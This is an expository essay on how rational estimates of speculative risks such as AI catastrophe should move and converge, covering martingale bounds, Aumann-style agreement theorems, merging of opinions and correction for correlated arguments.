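The average does limit how far an estimate is likely to rise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these limits in an essay on AI risk that he wrote after the release of GPT-4. Suppose a person's credence is p, and let q be the chance that it will at some point reach k times p. Imagine that they stop updating the moment it does. Stopping early doesn't change the expected value of a martingale, so their expected final credence is still p. With probability q it is at least kp, and otherwise it is at least zero. Therefore

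q × kp ≤ p, and so q ≤ 1/k

A coherent person can assign at most a 50% chance to their credence doubling and at most a 10% chance to it rising tenfold. When Anna was at 2%, the chance that she would ever reach 38% was at most 2/38, or about 5%. No comparable limit applies to a large fall. Ben, who also started at 2%, could have been up to 98% sure that his estimate would one day fall to 0.11%.

These limits are severe for people with very low estimates. Thorstad once put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later thought this was too high and doubted that such estimates make good methodological sense. Someone who holds that figure must think there is at most a 0.01% chance that evidence will ever raise their estimate above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster must think there is at most a 1%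 chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

Carlsmith uses the limits to question people who say they will worry once they see some particular sign. Suppose someone puts the risk from AI below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for it, but would put it above 1% if one did. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper within ten years, that possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, so their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

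He thinks that many people make this mistake about AI progress. They expect AI systems to become much more capable, but they leave the risk that those systems would pose out of their present estimate because the systems don't yet feel real. His illustration uses GPT-6, which was then only a future model. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate should therefore be

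0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But if they imagine the impressive model only dimly, they may guess that seeing it would move their estimate to only 20%, which gives 18% overall. They would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them at that point. When the model arrives and frightens them, they value the ticket at $50 but still have to sell it for $30.

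Carlsmith's main evidence is his own experience. He had published estimates of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI system would exist by then. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe when such systems arrived. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate of catastrophe. He had also seen others grow more worried after trying new models. As he acknowledges, some of them may have been responding to real surprises, such as faster progress or public warnings from experts, so their rising estimates aren't proof of a mistake on their own.

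The argument also depends on trusting one's later reaction. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more because he will have more information by then. He adds that if he meets advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he should take that reaction seriously too.

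### Rising before falling

A low estimate should usually be expected to fall, but it may be likely to rise first. Carlsmith takes an example from Katja Grace, in which someone in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign will say so after one mile. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them. Their credence in dying is therefore 8%, and they are 80% sure that it will rise to 10% in a mile, when they see no sign. Yet they think that they will probably survive, and that their credence will fall to zero when they reach a small waterfall.

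The estimate rises first because the person learns whether they will face the danger before learning how bad it is. Astronomers' estimates of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can rise and fall for similar reasons. Grace's other example is a long car trip that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The probability of an accident that day rises as departure approaches without a cancellation, then falls during the drive as less of the journey remains.

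Suppose someone thinks that human-level AI will probably arrive by 2070, that it carries a small risk of killing everyone, and that little evidence about this risk will be available before it arrives. They should expect to become more worried as the technology approaches, even if they expect everything to turn out well.

The expected rise is limited. In the boat, seeing no sign removes a 20% chance of safety, so the estimate grows by a factor of 1/0.8, from 8% to 10%. If the passenger jumps to 50% on seeing no sign, they must have learned something else about the waterfall, or their earlier estimate was wrong. If they can hear the waterfall's size from upstream, they should start getting evidence about it earlier. Carlsmith recalls a worried researcher who said they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only a priori arguments for comfort. This resembles the reasoning of the witches'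 accusers. If some observation would raise the estimate, not making that observation must lower it, if only slightly.

Carlsmith warns against applying this too literally. Asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato, a person might say one in 10⁵⁰ and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. By the 1/k rule, they should have been nearly certain that their estimate would never rise by this factor of ten billion. But the first number was never a considered credence based on a distribution of future credences. Many people's first estimates of speculative risks may be partly like this. Someone who decides that an old estimate was badly wrong should change it at once, even if they would earlier have thought such a large change very unlikely.

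Grace also suggested to him that a person may be able to keep only some of the evidence in mind at once. Their stated estimate would then depend on which considerations came to mind that day, and could swing without their learning anything. Such swings wouldn't follow the martingale rule. Someone who says 40% on days when they remember the arguments for catastrophe and 5% on other days can predict that an estimate of 40% will soon fall.

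### Why the least understood risks may worry people most

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay by Ben Garfinkel, starts the most plausible threats to human survival at a probability of about 10% and explains how those estimates should be expected to move. If there is a 10% chance that a threat is serious, there is a 90% chance that fully understanding it would make people less worried. Estimates for the risks people can come to understand will therefore mostly fall towards zero, while estimates for the rest will stay near 10%.

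Garfinkel illustrates this with two slot machines. Each either always pays or never pays, and a player gives each a 10% chance of always paying. Pulling the lever doesn't reveal whether the machine has paid, so the player has to learn by research. The first machine has a model number, so the player can call the manufacturer, but the second has no markings. The player will most likely soon learn that the first machine never pays, while still giving the second a 10% chance. They should then prefer the second machine, even though they had no reason to prefer it at the start.

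By the same reasoning, a rational community may worry most about the risks it understands least. Garfinkel points out that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which estimates the size of various existential risks, ranks engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers above nuclear war and climate change. Ord called the case for AI risk the most speculative in the book. People who put AI first may be right to do so given what they know now, while also thinking that better-informed observers will probably conclude they worried too much.

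The argument applies only if there are few candidate risks. One reader noted that if there were many slot machines, research should eventually find one that certainly pays, and the player could then ignore the unmarked one. Garfinkel agreed, but replied that only a handful of risks initially seem as though they might cause extinction or permanent collapse. He listed six: nuclear war, misaligned AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, climate change and overpopulation. If people can fully analyse five of these, and each independently has a 10% chance of being serious, the chance that all five prove harmless is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the unanalysed risk then ranks highest. In the other 41% of cases, at least one well-understood danger should worry people more. With twenty analysable risks, the chance that all prove harmless is only 12%.

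The starting figure matters too. The reader who preferred to start at about 2% was applying the martingale rule by averaging the estimates he expected to end up with. He accepted Garfinkel's general point about hard-to-analyse risks. At 2%, the unmarked machine would still outlast the marked one, but a person would have much less reason to care about it. Garfinkel's 10% therefore depends on being able to pick out the few most plausible risks before analysing them.

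Another reader suggested that society may stop activities that people can show to be dangerous, leaving the uncertain ones to worry about. This could produce the same ranking even if many understandable risks were real.

### How much movement is too much

The martingale property restricts the average of a person's future credences. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that the property also determines how much the person's credence should move in total. The paper measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a coherent person, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

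To prove this for a single change from p to p′, subtract the reduction in uncertainty from the movement and simplify:

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The present credence p is known, and the expected value of p′ is p, so the expected value of the right-hand side is zero. Adding up the steps gives the result for any longer period. If the person eventually learns the answer, their final uncertainty is zero, so the total expected movement is p(1 − p), whatever evidence they meet on the way.

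In Augenblick and Rabin's example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will land heads. This person's credence starts at 25%.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

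The four cases are equally likely, and their average movement is 3/16. This equals 0.25 × 0.75, the uncertainty at the start.

Individual paths can differ greatly from the average. Anna's ten changes have a total movement of about 0.166, more than eight times the 0.0196 that someone starting at 2% should expect even if they eventually learn the answer. Ben's total movement is 0.0018, about a ninetieth of Anna's, although he read the same considerations and weighed them the same way. Since movement is never negative, the chance of a total as large as Anna's is at most 0.0196/0.166, or about 12%. Her path is a little suspicious, but it isn't enough to show that she reasoned badly.

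A useful test therefore needs data from many paths. Augenblick and Rabin divide the average movement across the paths by the average reduction in uncertainty. A ratio above 1 indicates that people's estimates move too much for what they learn. This happens if they overreact to new evidence or forget part of what they knew, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias tend to push the ratio below 1. The test can also catch a fault that a calibration check misses. Someone who forgets everything except the latest piece of evidence may be perfectly calibrated, since their 80% forecasts can still come true 80% of the time, but their estimate will move far too much. The test is poor at detecting a wrong prior, though, and a person who consistently ignores some of the evidence can pass it.

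They applied the test to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events, made between 2011 and 2014 by 3,408 volunteers recruited largely through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. The ratio was 1.20, so the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Random errors in reporting would have had to be implausibly large to produce this excess. It also seems to be a fairly stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71. The forecasters earned money for taking part but not for being accurate, which may have made them less careful.

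An algorithm run by the baseball website FanGraphs estimated each team's chance of winning from past games in a similar situation. Its ratio over 11,753 games was 0.931, which means its estimates moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, for some 286,000 sporting events, had a ratio of 1.046, which dropped to 1.012 once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Markets may therefore cancel out some of individuals' excess movement, although the comparison is loose because the forecasters and the bettors faced very different questions.

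*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people treat arguments the same way, estimates of speculative risks should be especially unsteady, because readers of the literature on these risks meet a long series of weak considerations and few strong ones.

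### How often to expect a small change

Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* uses the same arithmetic to argue that frequent small changes can be rational. Suppose someone starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time until they reach 0 or 100%. Their expected movement is 0.25 and each step contributes 0.01², or 0.0001, so they should expect 2,500 steps. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is nearly five steps a week. Kwa expects fewer in practice, because some evidence comes in large pieces, but he guesses that ideal market prices would move by 1% in about half of all weeks.

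A critic named Lawrence replied that the count depends almost entirely on the size of the steps. With steps of ten points, a person at 50% should expect only 25 of them. In an extreme case, someone thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, with no warning. Their estimate then falls by about 0.1 points in a typical week, and the expected number of weeks with a change of more than one point is 0.5, because such a change happens only if the catastrophe does. All of these people have the same expected movement, but it may come in thousands of small changes or a single large one.

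The average number of steps is also misleading when the starting estimate is low. A person who starts at 1% and moves one point at a time should expect to take 99 steps, but has a 50% chance of reaching zero on the first. The average is high because a few paths are very long.

Kwa and Lawrence later agreed in a joint statement that weekly changes of 1% follow from some reasonable models but not others, and that the case with no warning is almost never realistic for a sufficiently capable reasoner. They noted that superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, make many small changes, and that rounding their forecasts into fewer, larger changes makes them less accurate. But they advised against trying to make a change every week, since people forecast better by thinking about the question than by counting their updates.

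A reader of the discussion noticed that their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe often moved by 5 points within one to three weeks. Starting from 50%, the expected number of such moves before the question is resolved is 0.25/0.05², or 100, which is ten a year over ten years. The reader concluded that they were updating too much, and Kwa partly agreed.

The expected movement is much smaller if the question stays open. Suppose that many people start at 30% and read about a risk for five years, largely independently of one another, and that half end up at 20% and half at 40%. Their average uncertainty has fallen from 0.21 to 0.20, so their average movement should be only 0.01. Four changes of 5 points produce that much movement. If each person had instead moved by 5 points every month, their movement would have been 0.15, fifteen times the reduction in uncertainty.

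## Theorems on when different people come to agree

Anna and Clara read the same ten considerations, gave them the same weights, and still ended at 3.3% and 29%. But mathematicians and economists have proved that, under certain assumptions, people must come to agree if the evidence they share never runs out or if they keep telling each other their estimates. These theorems help with a speculative risk only if their assumptions hold for it.

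### Evidence that never runs out

The statistician Leonard Savage published the simplest result in 1954. In it, two people consider a claim, and neither starts with a credence of 0 or 100%. They see a series of independent observations and agree on how probable each one is if the claim is true and if it is false. As the observations accumulate, both become nearly certain of the truth, so their credences converge.

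Turing's result implies that, if the catastrophe is coming, fifty considerations with a typical factor of two and an average total weight would raise Anna's credence from 2% to 99.97% and Clara's from 20% to 99.998%.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins removed most of Savage's restrictions in 1962. In their theorem, two people, Anna and Clara, watch the same endless stream of observations, which need not be independent, and they may disagree about what produces it. The theorem requires Anna's probabilities to be absolutely continuous with respect to Clara's, which means that if Clara gives something zero probability, Anna must too. Anna will then give probability 1 to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event in the rest of the stream shrinks towards zero. If Anna and Clara give zero probability to exactly the same things, both will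 give probability 1 to merging.

Whether two people meet the condition doesn't depend on how far apart their credences start. Nielsen and Stewart point out in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that credences of 99% and 1% satisfy it, while credences of 0.0001% and zero can violate it.

The proof compares how well the two people have predicted the stream so far:

Zₙ = (probability Anna gave to the first n observations) / (probability Clara gave to them)

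From Clara's point of view, this ratio is a martingale that never falls below zero, so it must converge. Absolute continuity guarantees that, from Anna's point of view, the limit is positive and finite. Each new observation multiplies the ratio by Anna's forecast of that observation divided by Clara's, so once the ratio has almost stopped changing, their forecasts must be almost the same. Extending this result from the next observation to the whole future takes more work. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the full argument.

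### How long merging takes

Neither theorem guarantees any particular speed of convergence. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic who thinks a coin has an 11% chance of landing heads and an optimist who thinks the chance is 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time. After 600 tosses, their forecasts of the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but their probabilities for events in the coin's long-run future still differ by as much as 23 points, down from 99 at the start. In 80 further simulations, with the coin's bias drawn from the sceptic's prior, this largest difference averaged 49 points after 500 tosses and 30 after 2,000. It shrank most slowly for coins that almost never landed heads, because the optimist had given such coins a tiny probability.

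Shared evidence can also increase disagreement before reducing it. In another of the lecture's examples, one person thinks five possibilities are equally likely, while another gives them probabilities of 0%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%. The largest gap between their probabilities for any one possibility is 20 percentage points. They will first learn whether the truth is among the first two possibilities or the last three. The first person expects this to widen the largest gap to 30 points on average, and the second expects about 23. Learning the exact answer then removes the gap.

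People can also be slow to agree about rare events. Morris (1995), in *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, compares two reasonable ways to start from ignorance about how often something happens. After s events in t periods, one puts the probability of an event in the next period at (s + 1)/(t + 2), and the other puts it at (s + ½)/(t + 1). Morris applied these formulas to investors learning how often an asset pays a dividend. If we apply them to a catastrophe that has not happened in 80 years, the estimates for next year are 1.2% and 0.6%. The difference in percentage points keeps shrinking as quiet years pass, but the first estimate always stays almost twice the second, so two people deciding how much to spend on prevention would still disagree by a factor of two.

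For a speculative risk, the larger difficulty is the requirement that the stream of evidence reveal the answer. Nobody can repeat the introduction of a new technology, as they could a coin toss, to see how often it destroys humanity. The evidence available beforehand is limited and may not settle whether the claim is true.

### Certain of their own success

In 1992 the philosopher John Earman objected that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not guarantee how quickly credences merge. He also objected to the phrase "almost surely", which mathematicians use for events of probability 1, because he thought people used it to hide unpleasant facts. The probability in the theorem comes from Anna's own prior, so the theorem shows only that she is certain her credences and Clara's will merge. Clark Glymour had made the same complaint about theorems on convergence to the truth, which show that a rational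 Bayesian is certain she will reach the truth, but not that she will reach it.

Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this confidence is a fault because it rules out reasonable modesty. He showed that, for some questions, the data streams that would keep an open-minded Bayesian from converging to the truth are typical in one mathematical sense, yet she must assign them a total probability of zero.

One reply is that an event with zero probability can still happen. Each infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one of them would occur. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's conclusion depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. A Bayesian who rejects this rule can doubt that she will reach the truth. On the speed of convergence, the philosopher Patrick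 Suppes held that a well-designed experiment gives results clear enough to overwhelm people's differing priors. This is a good answer for much of science, but it helps little where nobody can run the experiment.

Earman also considered defending absolute continuity on the grounds that agreeing on what to rule out may be part of what makes people members of the same scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this makes the assumption true by definition and leaves open whether real researchers satisfy it. They also prove what happens when the assumption fails slightly. Suppose every finite set of observations that Anna thinks possible is also possible for Clara, but Anna gives 10% to some infinite pattern that Clara has ruled out, and they otherwise satisfy absolute continuity. Anna must then be 90% sure that their credences will merge and 10% sure that they will end up as far apart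 as possible, leaving her no probability for a permanent moderate disagreement.

This may matter less in practice than it seems to, because people can disagree about a hypothesis and still make similar predictions. Suppose Clara thinks a coin's bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, while Anna gives a 10% chance to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 90% evenly over the same range. If the coin is fair, Anna becomes almost certain of that as tosses accumulate, while Clara still gives it probability zero. Yet both come to put the chance of heads on the next toss close to 50%.

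### Agreement by announcing estimates

Partway through their reading, Anna was at 38% and Ben was at 0.11% because they had studied different considerations. They could have agreed by telling each other everything, but Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that people with a common prior don't need to share that much. Their credences must be equal if those credences are common knowledge, meaning that both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has.

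The reason is that Anna's credence must be the same, say 30%, in every situation that remains possible given what is common knowledge. Otherwise, her credence would not be common knowledge. The average probability of the claim over all these situations is therefore 30%. If Ben's credence were 20%, the same argument would give an average of 20%. But because they share a prior, the average must be the same for both, so their credences can't differ.

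Aumann's own example shows that two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally probable scenarios, and the catastrophe happens in scenarios 1 and 4. The true scenario is 1. Anna knows only that it is 1 or 2, so her credence in the catastrophe is 50%. Ben knows only that it isn't 4, so his is 33%. Each can work out the other's credence, but Ben can't be sure that Anna knows his. He can't rule out scenario 3, in which Anna would know only that the scenario was 3 or 4 and couldn't tell whether his credence was 33% or 100%.

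If they take turns announcing their estimates, they soon agree:

| Speaker | Estimate | What the listener learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | Nothing, because she would say this in all four scenarios |
| Ben | 33% | It isn't scenario 4, in which he would have said 100% |
| Anna | 50% | It isn't scenario 3, in which she would now have said 0% |
| Ben | 50% | Nothing more, and they agree |

Anna's second announcement repeats her first, but it changes Ben's mind because she has kept to her estimate after hearing his.

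Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, recall their 1982 proof that such exchanges always end in agreement if there are finitely many possible states of the world. They could also construct cases in which two rational people repeat different estimates for any chosen number of rounds and then suddenly agree. They later showed that almost any finite exchange could come from two rational people with a common prior, as long as each immediately agrees when the other claims certainty. In one example, both people say 25% twice and then both say 75%. So when experts discuss a risk for months without converging, their estimates alone can't prove that anyone is being irrational.

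Long stand-offs are improbable, however. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed in 2005 that the number of messages two people need has a limit that doesn't depend on how much they know. The reason is closely related to Augenblick and Rabin's result about movement. For an onlooker who shares the prior and hears only the announcements, the announced estimates form a martingale. Their expected movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25. If two successive announcements have at least a probability δ of differing by at least ε, they add at least δε² to the expected movement. This can continue for at most

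1/(4δε²)

changes. With ε at 10 percentage points and δ at 10%, the limit is 250. The same reasoning bounds the chance of a stand-off. Two people who share a prior have at most about a 10% chance of getting into an exchange where the announced figure jumps between 5% and 40% twenty times. If this happens often, they probably don't share a prior or aren't responding to each other as the theorem requires.

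In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice then says 90%. In ordinary conversation, most people in her place would hope to raise Bob's estimate to perhaps 10% or 15%. But if the two share a common prior, Bob's replies must average 90% across all the situations in which the conversation so far would have led Alice to say 90%. Alice herself need not expect this average, although Aaronson says she should. In the four-scenario example, Anna starts at 50% and already knows that Ben will answer 33%.

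### What an exchange of estimates leaves out

Two people can agree without using everything they know. Suppose a catastrophe will happen only if two fair coins match, and Anna has seen one coin and Ben the other. Both say 50%, so they agree immediately, even though together they have enough information to know the answer. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, prove that near-agreement brings people close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything if their information has diminishing returns, meaning that each person's evidence is worth less once one has the other's. Arguments about risk are often worth more in combination. One expert may know that a technology is dangerous if a certain component becomes cheap, and another may know that the component is about to become cheap. If they exchange only probabilities, they could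 easily miss the danger they would see by exchanging reasons.

An estimate alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann imagines two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four tosses. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, a single announcement may not bring them to the same figure. They would agree sooner if they also reported the number of tosses. Reporting the resilience of an estimate of a speculative risk would serve a similar purpose.

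The common prior is the hardest assumption to satisfy. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly. This might count against Harsanyi's view, though such people may also suspect each other of systematic biases. Aumann thought it makes sense to exchange estimates to share information, but not to remove innate differences between priors. If Anna's 2% and Clara's 20% differ only because their priors differ, learning the other's number gives neither of them a reason to adopt it.

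Aaronson argues for common priors by asking what made two people's priors differ. Before the first influence that separated them, they presumably had the same prior. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson followed this reasoning back to differences in genes at conception. Aaronson asks how much confidence someone should place in an opinion that different genes would have reversed. Anna should therefore be less attached to her 2%, but the argument doesn't determine which prior she should use instead.

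Even people with a common prior would struggle to do the calculations. Aaronson designed a procedure that imitates ideal reasoners closely enough that nobody could tell the difference, but its running time grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the largest disagreement allowed. For agreement to within 10 percentage points, ε is 0.1 and 1/ε⁶ is a million. He describes the procedure as not yet practical.

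### Reading the same evidence in opposite ways

Suppose Dan and Eve both give a 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A laboratory accident then occurs, and the safeguards contain it. Dan thinks contained accidents are twice as likely if the technology is dangerous, while Eve thinks they are twice as likely if it is safe, because she expects most accidents with a dangerous technology to escape containment. More accidents follow, each independent of the others.

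| Contained accidents | Dan's estimate | Eve's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 31% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 47% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 78% | 0.35% |

Each contained accident adds 0.69 to Dan's log-odds and subtracts 0.69 from Eve's. Both apply Bayes' rule correctly, and neither has to be biased. Discussing why they interpret these accidents differently would help them more than collecting more examples.

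Nielsen and Stewart prove that evidence moves two people's credences in opposite directions, and further apart, exactly when one person's likelihood ratio is above 1, the other's is below 1, and the person with the ratio above 1 started with a credence at least as high as the other's. In one example, two pollsters give a party a 42% and a 58% chance of winning an election. When they learn who the candidates will be, their estimates move to 33% and 67%, because the first pollster considers the party's nominee the weaker of its two contenders and the second considers her the stronger.

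People who agree completely on a probability can also be driven apart by learning the same fact. Another of their examples uses a coin toss, but a moratorium on a technology can have the same structure. Suppose two experts both think there is a 50% chance that governments will adopt one. The first is 90% sure that a moratorium would prevent a catastrophe that will otherwise happen. The second is 90% sure that it would cause a catastrophe that would otherwise not happen. Each gives the remaining 10% to the other's view. Both therefore put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, despite their large disagreement about the moratorium's effects. If governments adopt the moratorium, the first expert's estimate falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. If governments reject it, the figures are reversed.

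In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed studies on whether it deters crime, and both sides became more convinced of their original views. Lee Ross, one of the experimenters, later wrote with Craig Anderson that no sound method of weighing evidence could have this result. Nielsen and Stewart's theorem shows that this claim was too strong, although it doesn't show that the people in the experiment reasoned well.

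An endless record of accidents would not necessarily make Dan and Eve agree either. Suppose Dan expects contained accidents in 60% of years if the technology is dangerous and 30% if it is safe, while Eve expects the reverse. If such accidents keep happening in 60% of years, Dan becomes almost certain that the technology is dangerous and Eve that it is safe. They also come to make the same forecast for next year, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict. They still disagree about the danger because they can't tell from the record whether frequent contained accidents are a sign of danger or of safety.

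### Slight doubt about how to read the evidence

Dan and Eve were each sure of their own reading. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016 that slight uncertainty about how to read the evidence can also prevent agreement, even with infinite shared data.

Suppose Anna and Clara both think that contained accidents will happen in either 60% or 30% of years. If the technology is dangerous, both are 95% sure that the figure will be 60%, and if it is safe, both are 95% sure that it will be 30%. After enough years they know the true frequency exactly, and it is 60%. The entire record then has a likelihood ratio of

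0.95/0.05 = 19

Anna's credence rises from 2% to 28%, and Clara's from 20% to 83%. If they had been completely sure how to read the accidents, both would have approached 100%. Because they have a 5% doubt about this, even an infinite record counts only as much as a single consideration with a weight of about 2.9. They could have known from the start that their log-odds would stay 2.51 apart.

In this example, reducing the doubt would narrow the gap between the two probabilities. With a doubt of 0.01%, the ratio would be 9,999, and both would end above 99%. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that reducing doubt doesn't always narrow the gap. Suppose the observed frequency turns out to be 45%, which neither Dan nor Eve expected. Dan had given this result a chance of 1 in 1,000 if the technology is dangerous and 1 in 10,000 if it is safe, and Eve had reversed these chances. Their likelihood ratios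 are 10 and 1/10, and making all four chances a million times smaller would leave those ratios unchanged. Such surprises need not be rare. If two people are each nearly sure of slightly different frequencies, an endless record will eventually show that at least one of them is wrong, and that person must then rely on possibilities they had thought very unlikely.

This problem is likely to be severe for speculative risks. Nobody knows how often people can find plausible arguments that a harmless technology will cause a catastrophe, and that uncertainty affects every argument of this sort. A hundred more of them may therefore provide little more evidence than the first few.

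### People who learn by thinking

All these theorems describe ideal Bayesians, who learn nothing from argument alone. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that does learn by thinking. It gives a credence to every claim in a formal language and revises them each day while a separate process slowly proves theorems.

The algorithm treats credences as market prices, so a 40% credence in a claim is a price of 40 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the claim is true. It sets prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Every credence therefore converges to a limit. If the price of some claim kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could make unlimited profits with the simple strategy of buying below 40 cents and selling above 60.

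Credence in a claim approaches 100% if the process eventually proves it and zero if the process eventually disproves it. The algorithm can also learn to assign high credence to a whole family of theorems before the process proves each one. If the process never settles a claim, two reasoners that both meet the market condition may end up with different credences in it, even if they follow every argument forever.

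The result gives almost no information about how soon a credence will settle. A reasoner could hold absurd credences for the first billion days and still meet the condition, because a trader could gain only a limited amount in that time. There also can't be a general formula for the waiting time. If there were, we could calculate when to check the credence in any claim of arithmetic, and whether it was near 100% or near zero would separate the provable claims from the disprovable ones. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can do this. So someone who has thought about a risk for ten years and is now at 40% can't use the theorem to tell whether their estimate will settle near 40%.

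## When the survey of considerations is incomplete, repetitive or one-sided

Anna and Ben both ended at 3.3% because they had found all ten considerations, the ten were independent, and they had judged each weight correctly. These conditions rarely hold for real speculative risks. Many arguments repeat one another, and some contain mistakes. A reader may have seen far more arguments on one side than on the other, and nobody may have thought of the most important consideration yet.

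### Arguments that repeat one another

Suppose someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 2% reads twenty arguments that it will happen, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the arguments are independent, their combined ratio is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which raises the reader's estimate to 98.5%. If the arguments overlap, this calculation counts some of the same evidence several times.

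The correlation r between two arguments measures how strongly they tend to mislead or inform together. It is 0 if one argument's errors have nothing to do with the other's, and 1 if the two are the same argument in different words. Suppose the weights of n considerations all have variance v when the truth is held fixed, and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent considerations would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal, as *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) does for votes, gives the number of independent considerations that the n are worth:

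effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 10 arguments count as | 100 arguments count as | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the weights of n arguments (their log likelihood ratios) follow Turing's normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation r, a reader can correct for the overlap by dividing the sum of the weights by 1 + (n − 1)r. As n grows, the arguments' combined worth approaches that of 1/r independent arguments. For twenty arguments with a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, which reduces the combined likelihood ratio from 3,300 to 5.4. A reader who started at 2% should then assign the risk a probability of 10% instead of 98.5%.

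Overlap also makes a large literature much less reliable. A hundred considerations with a typical factor of two together favour the wrong side only 0.03% of the time if they are independent, but about 22% of the time if their correlation is 0.2. A reader who added up their weights without correcting for the correlation would still get a combined ratio above about 150, in one direction or the other, nine times out of ten.

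Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the same limit for equally correlated experts, who together are worth no more than 1/r independent experts, where r is the correlation between any two of them. The limit can be very low in practice. In an experiment by Kohli, reported in *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), nine AI systems from seven model families judged the same language tasks and provided about as much information as two independent votes. If the systems were equally correlated, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

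*The Phases of Hierarchy* points out that the effective number can understate a majority's accuracy when the dependence takes another form. Suppose 1,001 people are each right 60% of the time, with a 20% chance that they all copy one person and an 80% chance that they judge independently. Every pair then has a correlation of 0.2, so the formula counts them as about five people, and a majority of five independent people would be right 68% of the time. But the majority of the 1,001 is right about 92% of the time, because it is almost always right when they judge independently.

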